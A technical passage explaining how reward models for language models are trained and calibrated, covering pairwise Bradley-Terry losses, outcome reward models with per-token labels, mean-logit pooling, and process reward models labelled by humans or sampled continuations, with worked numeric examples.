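This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, by the proper-scoring argument. If three of four annotators prefer Solution A, the best score gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Training on the four votes as separate examples gives the same average loss, but reducing them to one majority label loses the split between annotators. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that typical alignment datasets do this, which they find surprising because BCE on vote shares is the true likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. Across their four datasets, the average share of annotators in the majority ranged from 63% to 84%. A head trained on majority labels would learn to predict probabilities near 100% for the same pairs.

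Vote shares from three or four people are noisy, but the noise does not bias the result. BCE is linear in the label, so over many similar pairs the noise averages out and the loss is still lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share.

The same loss can handle ties by setting q = 0.5, which puts its minimum at a score gap of zero. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) treated ties this way and used hard labels for all other comparisons, discarding the recorded strength of preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* left out ties and the weakest preferences. A head trained on such filtered data learns how often people prefer a response when they have a clear preference. That rate will usually be further from 50% than the rate for all pairs.

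Label smoothing needs no extra annotators. It replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, so the loss for each pair is lowest when the score gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 for ε = 0.1, and rises if the gap grows further. This keeps score gaps from growing without limit, but it assumes the same uncertainty for every pair, whether annotators were unanimous or split. Halpern and colleagues distinguish it from vote shares for that reason.

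A margin m replaces Δ with Δ − m in the loss, so the chosen response has to lead by m before the loss falls to 0.693, the value for a tie without a margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this among the remedies for the Bradley-Terry model's weaknesses. A margin can help ranking by keeping the gradient larger on pairs that the model barely gets right, and a developer can set a larger margin where annotators reported a strong preference. But a margin makes overconfidence worse. The table shows the score gap Δ with the lowest expected loss when 70% of annotators prefer one response.

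| Training label | Best gap Δ | σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes, or the vote share 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Individual votes, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Individual votes, with a margin of 1 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| Majority label, smoothed with ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Majority label | no limit | approaches 1 |

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with an ensemble. Each member votes for the response that it scores higher, and the ensemble is calibrated if the weighted share of members voting for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They trained members one after another on Llama-3-8B, each on the error left by those before it. On all four datasets, two to four members were enough to match the annotators' vote shares more closely than any single model that always votes for one side could. The gains levelled off at around six members.

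A single all-or-nothing vote is a weak baseline, though. If 75% of annotators prefer a response, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.0625, but a single head with a score gap of 1.10 has an error of zero when the gap goes through a sigmoid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is more accurate than a single head trained on vote shares. The ensemble's advantage is that it can represent preferences that form a cycle. If a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three reward models with one ranking each reproduce these shares exactly, but a single head can't, because its score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The best it can do is score all three responses equally.

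### Several comparisons from one prompt

A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's loss for a prompt is the average over all of them:

L = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ ln σ(r_winner − r_loser).

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports much better validation accuracy and log loss with this grouped version than with shuffled pairs. Grouping also takes less computation, because the network runs once for each of nine responses, while 36 separate pairs would need 72 runs. Lambert explains that without dividing by the number of pairs, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

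The gradient of the grouped loss with respect to each response's score is the response's expected wins under the current scores minus its actual wins, all divided by the number of pairs. Suppose the head starts by giving four responses the same score, so each has 1.5 expected wins. If their actual wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gradients are −0.25, −0.083, 0.083 and 0.25. A gradient descent step on the scores raises the first two and lowers the last two, with the middle two changing a third as much as the others.

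Training converges when each response's expected wins match its actual wins. If all pairs are equally common, the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when preferences depend on information missing from the model's input, Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count rather than the average benefit. For example, if 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer and 40% badly need a long one, the short answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, even if the long one does more good overall.

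The order can also depend on how developers select the pairs. In the same paper, which studies models that predict the outcomes of actions, most candidates came from the model's own predictions, so some pairs were far more common than others. The order at the optimum then differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. Reward-model data often consist of samples from a few language models, so the same could well happen with reward models, at least where annotators' preferences don't fit a single scale.

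### Scoring several responses in one sequence

Yang and colleagues, whose model scores N responses in one sequence, don't split the group into pairs. They apply a softmax loss to all N scores:

L = −ln [e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_N))].

With two responses, this loss is the pairwise loss. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the model gives the first response a 64% chance of being the best, and the loss is 0.44 if that response is labelled best. The gradient on each score is again prediction minus label, so the four gradients are −0.356, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Training pushes down the highest of the other three scores the most. The loss doesn't use the order of those three responses, even if the annotators ranked them. The Plackett-Luce loss does, by treating a ranking as a choice of the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. It did slightly worse, with an average accuracy of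 63.8% against 64.8%.

Results on individual benchmarks help explain why joint scoring gained much less on a Qwen3 model than on Molmo2-4B. On the Qwen3 model, joint scoring raised accuracy at picking the best of four responses from 49.6% to 58.8% for images and from 40.6% to 47.5% for videos. But separate scoring was better by 2 to 4 percentage points on all three image benchmarks with only two responses per item. Joint scoring thus seems most useful for comparing many candidates. However, the separate model used the pairwise loss and the joint model used the softmax loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of joint scoring. Training a separate-scoring model with the softmax loss would show how much of the gain comes from letting later responses attend to earlier ones.

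The Molmo2-4B version was trained on the full 436,000 preference samples, 35% of which had more than two responses. It averaged 71.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 as a judge. Yang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model for reinforcement learning with GRPO, four responses at a time. Training with the joint model raised the win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%. The win rate reached 55.8% with the best of several configurations for the separate model.

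Joint scoring makes the offset problem worse. Adding the same constant to all N scores leaves the softmax loss unchanged, and that constant can now depend on the whole group as well as on the prompt. If a developer splits 32 attempts at one problem into eight groups of four, the eight winners' scores are not comparable, so the model has to score the winners together in another round. With a head that scores responses separately, the developer could pick the highest-scoring of the 32 without another round.

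### Measured calibration of score differences

*RewardUQ* (2026) computes ECE for pairs, with a win for the first response as the positive label. If the data always list the chosen response first, every label is 1 and even a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident. The order therefore has to be random, or the higher-scoring response has to come first.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* took the second approach. For each size of score gap Δ, it plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response against the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which gives 88% for a gap of 2. Models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied.

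Anthropic typically trained these models for a single epoch, which helps explain the good result despite the argument about runaway gaps. Each pair is new to the model when it trains on it, so lowering the training loss is close to lowering the loss on new data. The result is limited to responses like those in the training data and to the range of scores that Anthropic tested. The paper reports significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher. Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair had high scores, which is partly to be expected because two good responses tend to have similar scores.

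More recent evidence comes from Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, who tested the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt and four responses, one of them correct. They left out one of the six categories, Ties, because its items can have several correct answers. For each item, the four scores give four probabilities of being the best response, and they computed ECE over all these predictions in ten bins of equal width. (Their printed formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so this works only if r stands for the exponentiated score.)

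Models with low ECE tended to have high accuracy, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for Math and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in Safety and Focus, while in mathematics one small slip makes a whole answer wrong. Solution B, for example, is wrong because of a single subtraction error.

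Pairwise training does not guarantee good calibration on this test, which compares four responses at once. If one response scores 2 points higher than each of the other three, it should win each single comparison 88% of the time, but the softmax gives it only a 71% chance of being the best of the four. The 71% is right only if the Bradley-Terry assumptions extend from pairs to groups. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still be miscalibrated about which item comes first. They also saw a related failure in small experiments on film and political preferences, where a set of pairwise classifiers was well calibrated on pairs but a ranking model fitted to their outputs was not. The labels differ too, since RewardBench 2 records which response is correct and the heads were trained on which one people prefer. A head that accurately predicts its own annotators'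 votes could therefore have a high ECE on this benchmark.

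## One outcome label applied at every token

Pairwise training leaves a head without an absolute scale. Outcome labels provide one, because each solution has its own target of 0 or 1. A developer could apply this label only at the last token. The earliest outcome reward models applied it at every token of the solution instead. Lambert gives the loss for a solution of T tokens, with outcome label r and a logit z_t at each token, as

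L = −(1/T) · Σ [r ln σ(z_t) + (1 − r) ln(1 − σ(z_t))].

The code copies the label onto each token of the solution and masks the prompt. (Lambert's own code averages over all the labelled tokens in a batch, which gives long solutions more weight than this formula does.) In the pencil problem, every token of Solution A gets a 1 and every token of Solution B gets a 0. The step "3 × 12 = 36 pencils" appears in both solutions, so its tokens get a 1 in A and a 0 in B.

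### The target at each token is the prefix value

This looks like a labelling error, but the loss can make good use of it. The two solutions are identical up to "36 − 8 =". In a causal model their hidden states are identical up to that point too, so the head must give both the same score there, although one label is 1 and the other 0. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions that begin this way and 78 of them end with the right answer. By the proper-scoring argument, the score with the lowest loss at that point is 0.78. In general, the best score at token t is

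V_t = P(r = 1 | the problem and the first t tokens).

The prefix value is the probability that the solution will end correctly given only the text so far. The outcome label copied to each token is a noisy but unbiased sample of the prefix value at that token.

The value of a prefix depends on the model that writes the rest, so it is higher if a stronger model continues the same text. It does not measure whether the text so far is correct. A prefix that contains a mistake can have a high value if the model usually corrects such mistakes, and the value can be low after a correct first step if the rest of the problem is hard.

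The labels are quite noisy. Beyond the first few tokens, most prefixes occur only once in a training set, so the head rarely gets several labels for the same prefix and has to generalise from similar prefixes. A 200-token solution adds 200 terms to the loss, but they all share one outcome label, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Why prefix values cannot drift

Suppose that after "36 − 8 =" the model writes 28 with probability 0.8, and 95% of those solutions end correctly. Otherwise it writes a wrong number, and only 10% recover. The value before the number is then

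0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

The next token moves the value up by 0.17 with probability 0.8, or down by 0.68 with probability 0.2. The expected change is 0.136 − 0.136 = 0. The same is true at any token, because the probability of ending correctly is the average of the probabilities after each possible next token v, weighted by how likely each token is:

V_t = Σ P(v | first t tokens) · P(r = 1 | first t tokens, then v) = E[V_(t+1) | first t tokens].

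A sequence with this property is called a martingale. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity for continuations of any length. If scores halfway through a solution were reliably followed by lower ones, either the halfway scores would be too high or the later ones too low, and correcting them would reduce the loss.

The average has to include everything the model might write. Among solutions that end correctly, 97% wrote 28, so their average value rises from 0.78 to 0.93 at that token, while the average for solutions that end incorrectly falls to 0.25. A plot of scores for correct solutions only will therefore slope upward even if the head is perfect.

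This gives a test that needs no labels. Over many new solutions from the model that wrote the training data, the average score at the first token and the average at the last should both equal the share of correct solutions. If the two averages differ, at least one is miscalibrated. The size of the score changes gives a second test. Changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final value, which is at most V(1 − V) for a starting value V. From 0.78, the squared changes over a whole solution should add up to no more than 0.172 on average. If they add up to more, the scores are changing with details that don't affect the outcome.

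The lowest achievable loss also changes along the solution. In the example, it is 0.527 just before the number and averages 0.224 just after it. A per-token model will therefore usually have a higher loss than a last-token model, even if it is the better model, so their losses should not be compared directly.

### The verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues

The method comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters, and wanted to improve results on GSM8K, their new dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They called the reward model a verifier. The recipe had three steps:

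1. Fine-tune a generator for two epochs on the 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem, and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a separate verifier on these solutions, about 750,000 in all, for a single epoch.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" stopped training the generator after two epochs because further training made its samples too similar. The chance that at least one of 100 samples was right peaked within the first few epochs and then fell, even as the accuracy of single answers kept improving. The labels were easy to produce but imperfect, since some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and were still labelled correct.

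Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in the vocabulary, took its logit at each position, multiplied it by a learned gain and added a learned bias. The gain and bias were the only parameters specific to the head. Like other heads built on vocabulary tokens, it is equivalent to a linear head, here with a rescaled row of the vocabulary layer as its weights. The verifier still used the other logits to predict text, and its total loss was the verifier loss plus the ordinary next-token loss, weighted equally. The two kinds of data were also mixed equally, which meant repeating the original solutions 100 times because there were 100 sampled solutions for each one. Adding the next-token loss improved the results, and starting the verifier from the generator's weights instead of the original GPT-3's improved them slightly.

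The default loss was squared error, but Cobbe and colleagues found that switching to BCE had a negligible effect. This is unsurprising, because both losses are strictly proper.

To answer a test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. With small training sets, the verifier didn't help. Even with the full set, results improved only up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse. A larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that scores very highly.

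### Every token or only the last

Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that made a single prediction after the whole solution. It improved faster at first but soon showed signs of overfitting. The per-token verifier was still improving late in training and ended up performing better. They suggest that predicting the value at every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning and not just memorise the final answer.

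The verifier trains on 100 solutions to each problem, and nearly all the correct ones end in the same number. At the last token, the head can therefore get a very low training loss by memorising each problem's answer, without checking any arithmetic. It can't do this at tokens before the answer appears. There it can still memorise how often the generator solves each problem, but to lower the loss further it must learn which partial solutions are likely to end correctly.

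A further experiment weakens the case for per-token labels. When Cobbe and colleagues applied 20% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the last-token verifier performed about as well as the per-token one, which gained only a little from dropout. So the per-token loss seems to have helped mostly by preventing overfitting, and a developer who only needs to rank finished solutions may get the same benefit from another regulariser. Dropout can't provide the per-token loss's separate benefit of scores at earlier tokens.

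Cobbe and colleagues show these scores for five hand-picked solutions. In one correct solution, the score starts low and rises, which they attribute to the large share of wrong solutions in the verifier's training data. That can explain the low start, but given the no-drift property, we should expect the score to rise in any solution picked for being right. In another solution, the scores start high and fall, ending low after the solution gives a total of $64 instead of $88. A third reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and gets a low score. Its training label would have been 1, so the low score is an error under the loss, although a useful one. The verifier had evidently learned signs of sound reasoning as well as of right answers.

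A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. Such heuristics can give well-calibrated prefix values for one generator's solutions but fail on another's.

### What later work kept

The name "outcome reward model" came a year later, and Lambert traces it to a 2022 paper that compared outcome and process supervision. By his account, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the 2023 OpenAI paper on process supervision, still copied the outcome label to every token and applied cross-entropy at each one, but dropped the language-modelling loss. Joint training did not remain the default, and Lambert's example code uses an ordinary linear head instead of the gain and bias.

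The term "ORM" has since been used more loosely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines an ORM as a model that gives one score to a complete response, which may stand for correctness, human preference or some other measure of quality. Some work also uses the term for models trained with the pairwise loss on a right and a wrong solution, which Lambert classes as Bradley-Terry models. A published model called an ORM therefore may not produce meaningful scores at intermediate tokens.

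Lambert also distinguishes ORMs from value functions, which reinforcement learning uses to predict future reward from a partial output. Developers train an ORM on a fixed set of labelled solutions, but they update a value function on fresh samples as the language model changes. He also describes an ORM as learning whether each token is correct, which is hard to accept because a copied outcome label contains no information about individual tokens. If the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end, both kinds of model learn to predict the prefix value, and Cobbe and colleagues call their verifier a token-level value function. The two differ because an ORM's values are for continuations by the generator that wrote the training data, so they go out of date as the language model improves.

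### Averaging the logits first

A simpler loss averages the logits over the solution, then applies one sigmoid and one BCE:

p̄ = σ((1/T) · Σ z_t), L = −[r ln p̄ + (1 − r) ln(1 − p̄)].

Lambert attributes this method, mean-logit pooling, to *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025). It trains something different from the per-token loss, despite looking like a minor rearrangement of it. The table uses a three-token solution with label 1 and logits of 2, 0 and −1. Its two gradient columns show the slope of the total loss with respect to each token's logit.

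| Logit | σ(z) | Loss at this token | Gradient, mean of losses | Gradient, mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.040 | −0.139 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.167 | −0.139 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.244 | −0.139 |

The mean of the three losses is 0.711. The mean logit is 1/3, which gives a probability of 0.583 and a loss of 0.540.

Pooling always gives the lower loss unless all the logits are equal. The loss for label 1 is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and its second derivative with respect to the logit z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always positive. The loss is therefore convex, so its value at the average logit is never above the average of its values at the individual logits (Jensen's inequality). With label 0, the per-token loss is 1.044 and the pooled loss is 0.874, and the gap is 0.171, the same as with label 1. The gap doesn't depend on the label because BCE for label 0 exceeds BCE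 for label 1 by exactly z, and a linear term contributes the same amount whether the averaging happens before or after the loss is computed. The per-token loss is therefore the pooled loss plus a penalty for differences between the tokens' logits. For small differences, the penalty is about half of p̄(1 − p̄) times the variance of the logits.

The gradients differ more than the losses. Under the per-token loss, the gradient on each logit is that token's own error, (σ(z_t) − r)/T, so it is six times as large for the third token as for the first. Under pooling, every logit gets the same gradient, (σ(z̄) − r)/T, where z̄ is the mean logit.

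Pooling therefore trains only the pooled score as a probability. The logits (2, 0, −1), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (10, 0, −9) all have the same pooled loss, although the first token's sigmoid is 0.881, 0.583 and 0.99995 respectively.

Applying the loss to the mean logit can force individual scores to be extreme. Suppose a solution of 100 tokens makes a fatal mistake at token 80, and the right overall probability is 0.1, a logit of −2.2. The first 79 tokens come before the mistake, so their hidden states can't reflect it. If their logits are 0, the other 21 must average −10.5, a probability of about 0.00003, to bring the mean down to −2.2. A per-token loss would train the head to output −2.2 at each of those 21 tokens.

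Lyu and colleagues trained their head with the pooled loss but used it one token at a time. They were training a language model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with only right/wrong rewards, and they applied a sigmoid to each token's logit to decide how much weight the token should get in the update. Adding these weights raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 87.6% to 89.0%, a gain equivalent to seven problems. This suggests that the token scores carry some useful information about which tokens matter, which is enough for weighting them, but it isn't evidence that a token scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of leading to a right answer.

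Lyu and colleagues made two other choices that affect what the head learns. They initialised it at zero, so every token had a score of 0.5 before training, and they used one right and one wrong solution to each question. Because half the solutions to every question are right, the head can't lower its loss by recognising hard questions. But even the pooled score is then a probability for a balanced set, so it will usually be too low if the language model actually solves a question 80% of the time.

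### A pairwise loss on averaged token scores

Averaging over tokens also works with preference labels. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) averages the token scores within each response and applies the pairwise loss to the difference between the chosen and rejected averages. Zhang, Hong and Yu wanted to score unfinished text so that a language model could look ahead while writing. Their algorithm generates two continuations of ten tokens, extends each in two ways, and reads the score at the end of each of the four branches. It then keeps whichever of the two initial continuations leads to the highest score.

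This loss stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt, as in any pairwise training, or if scores shift between tokens without changing their average, as in mean-logit pooling. The loss therefore doesn't require the score at token 10 to forecast the final reward, although the search uses it as a forecast. However, the search only compares continuations of the same text, usually at the same length, so offsets that depend only on the prompt or the position cancel.

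The scores were informative enough to improve the model's responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged, the search had a win rate of 79.7% against greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Zhang, Hong and Yu also fine-tuned the language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The fine-tuned model alone had a win rate of 82.6% against the original model, and adding the search raised it to 89.4%.

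But the reward model that had labelled the training pairs also judged all these comparisons. The win rates therefore show that the token scores can predict that model's judgements, and people might disagree with many of those. Widening the search also tended to make the results worse. Zhang, Hong and Yu attribute this to noise in the token scores, since with more branches the search has more chances to select an overrated one.

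Their comparison of heads is useful for anyone who wants token scores from a frozen model. A small reward network of 35.7 million parameters that ran alongside every layer predicted the final reward from partial text better than either a single-layer head with about 4,000 parameters or a four-layer head with 50.3 million parameters on top of the model. The final hidden state, which the language model uses to predict the next token, apparently lacks some of the information needed to predict how the whole response will turn out.

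### Tying neighbouring scores together

Zhou and colleagues start from the no-drift identity, under which the present value equals the expected value after the next token. If the next token has probability 0.99 and the value after it is 0.9, the present value must be between 0.891 and 0.901, whatever the values after the other possible tokens. If the next token has probability 0.5 instead, the range is 0.45 to 0.95. Neighbouring scores should therefore be close when the generator was nearly certain of the token between them.

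One method keeps the pairwise loss on the final score, with a weight of 0.9, and adds a per-token BCE with a weight of 0.1. Every token gets its response's label, which is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Because the raw scores tend to be near 0 or 1, the method subtracts the other response's average logit before applying the sigmoid. Each BCE term is weighted by the product of two probabilities: the generator's probability of the token between the two neighbouring positions, and the probability that the neighbour's score gives to the copied label. A token therefore counts more when the neighbour's score already favours that label.

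The second factor has a side effect. Suppose a share q of the responses that pass through some prefix have label 1, and that neighbouring scores are equal, at p. Leaving out the generator's probability, the expected gradient on the logit is

−q · p(1 − p) + (1 − q) · (1 − p)p = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

This gradient is zero at q = 0.5 and negative for any q above that, whatever the score, so training pushes p toward 1. The absolute error, the improper loss discussed earlier, has the same gradient. The pairwise loss may limit this push to some extent, but the added term can't be relied on to produce calibrated prefix values, even though calibrated values satisfy the identity it is based on.

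The method works for ranking. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a baseline reward model that adds a small language-modelling loss to the pairwise loss, much as Cobbe and colleagues did. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on outcome labels, using four solutions per question from a single generator. When this model picked among 2 to 16 solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for MATH-500 problems, its picks were correct 48.6% of the time on average, against 46.7% for the baseline.

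Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from the neighbour's score. Accuracy was still 75.2% without the generator's probabilities, but fell to 73.5%, barely above the baseline, without the neighbour's score. Removing that score leaves BCE with copied labels, weighted only by the generator's probabilities, so copying a preference label onto every token seems to add little.

The clearest effect was on the scores before the last token. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final score in an 8-billion-parameter version of each model with a weighted average over tokens, giving each token 0.9 times the weight of the next. This puts about nine tenths of the weight on tokens before the last. The baseline's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 76.0%, while their own model's barely changed, from 86.8% to 86.9%. With a factor of 0.5, which puts half the weight on the last token, their model reached 89.1% and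 the baseline 86.8%. The baseline's reward loss had applied only to the final score, so its earlier scores were never trained directly.

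## Per-step labels: binary cross-entropy at the end of each step

A copied outcome label trains scores in the middle of a solution although nobody has judged the middle. A process reward model learns from a separate judgement of each step. The training code reads a logit z_i at the end of step i and compares it with that step's label y_i:

L = −Σ [y_i ln σ(z_i) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − σ(z_i))].

Lambert writes the loss as this sum over the labelled steps, while *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) divides the sum by the number of steps. For a single solution, dividing changes only the scale of the loss.

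### One labelled solution

In Solution B to the pencil problem, the second step wrongly gives 36 − 8 = 26. Suppose the code adds a special token after each step, and an annotator labels the first step 1 and the second 0, then stops. The head outputs logits of 2.5, −0.5 and −1 at the three special tokens.

| Scoring position | Label | Logit | σ(z) | Loss | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
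| End of step 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 | −0.076 |
| End of step 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| End of step 3 | none | −1 | 0.269 | none | none |

The loss is 0.553 in total, or 0.276 per label. The code masks all the other tokens, including the problem and the words of each step. Masking removes a token's output from the loss, but the update still changes how the network processes the earlier tokens, because the hidden state at a special token depends on them through attention.

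Solution A begins with the same step, and its first special token also has the label 1, so the best score there is close to 1. With copied outcome labels, the best score would be the prefix value, roughly 0.78 in the earlier example.

Many process reward models compare the logits of two vocabulary tokens instead of using a new head. In *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning models, the language model learns to predict "+" or "−" right after a special step token, and the loss ignores all other positions. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) uses a similar layout and turns the two logits into a score with a softmax or a sigmoid. The softmax and the sigmoid give the same score only if the code applies the sigmoid to the difference between the logits.

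### What counts as a correct step

The loss is the same whoever supplies the labels, but the score can only predict the kind of label the head was trained on. The table shows five ways to label Solution B. For the last two, a language model finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step. Suppose six of the eight continuations from the first step reach the right answer, but only one from the second and none from the third.

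| Labelling rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each calculation by itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop at the first error | 1 | 0 | none |
| Count everything after an error as wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if any continuation is right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of continuations that are right | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the score is the probability that a step is valid given what it starts from, so 26 ÷ 2 = 13 deserves a high score. Under the third, it is the probability that the solution contains no error so far. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) followed the third rule. They looked for the first significant error, and every step after it counted as incorrect.

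If the labels stop at the first error, the head learns the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are. It gets no training on steps after a mistake, so its score for Solution B's third step is an extrapolation. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* avoids relying on such scores by using the model only to find the first step whose score falls below a threshold, usually 0.5.

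### Human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for solution steps. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

Annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions define a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also makes progress toward the solution. All other steps are negative, so a true statement can be labelled negative if it involves a calculation that is hard to check. The neutral label let Lightman and colleagues decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. They trained the model to predict all three labels, as a single token after each step, and found that counting neutral as positive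 worked best when scoring solutions.

The annotators saw the right final answer but no worked solution. Their labels therefore depend partly on the outcome, since someone who knows that 13 is wrong will presumably look harder for a mistake. To qualify, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Some disagreement remained. By the proper-scoring argument, the best score for a contested step is the share of annotators who would approve it.

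For most of the dataset, annotators stopped at the first negative step, which kept labelling costs down and made step labels easier to compare with outcome labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is correct. For an incorrect one, both indicate a mistake, but only the step labels show where it is. Stopping at the first mistake also gives incorrect solutions fewer labels than correct ones of the same length, which biases some ways of averaging the loss.

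Lightman and colleagues trained for two epochs and needed low learning rates to keep training stable. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 samples 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. However, the two models had different training data, and the outcome model's set, drawn from ordinary samples, was about ten times larger. The process model was trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly, which skews the labels but yields more information per label.

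A smaller experiment removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small models on identical solutions, with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking one more as wrong adds little information. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking the final answer, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

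### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced annotators with a language model that they call a completer. For each step, the recipe is:

1. Cut the solution off at the end of the step.
2. Have the completer finish it N times.
3. Compare each final answer with the known right answer.
4. Label the step 1 if any continuation is right and 0 otherwise (a hard label), or use the share that is right (a soft or fractional label).

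They used N = 8 and labelled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. At six steps per solution, this labelling would take about 21 million continuations.

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, and 85% accurate with a 13-billion-parameter completer. Older methods that compare steps with reference solutions reached 61% to 76%. The hard labels became less accurate with more than four continuations per step, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false positives.

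This is because a hard label is 1 if at least one of N sampled continuations is right. If a share v of continuations from some point are right, the average label there is 1 − (1 − v)^N, which is also the score with the lowest average BCE.

| Prefix value v | Average fractional label | Hard label, N = 4 | Hard label, N = 8 | Hard label, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
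| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the running example, the model recovers from the subtraction error 10% of the time. The wrong step therefore has a 57% chance of getting a label of 1 with eight continuations, and an 81% chance with sixteen. If a head trained on hard labels with N = 8 gives a score of 0.9, the corresponding prefix value is 0.25. The score therefore doesn't measure the chance of a right answer or the chance that the step is correct.

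*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, which means that v is above zero. Hard labels do estimate correctness in this sense. The definition assumes that a solution with an incorrect step never reaches the right answer. But language models often notice and repair their mistakes, so in practice v is above zero for nearly every prefix, and with enough continuations almost every hard label would be 1.

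Neither kind of label, nor the prefix value itself, can distinguish a wrong step from a correct step that leaves a hard problem still to solve. The labels also depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues found that completers did worse on problems that were not in their training data.

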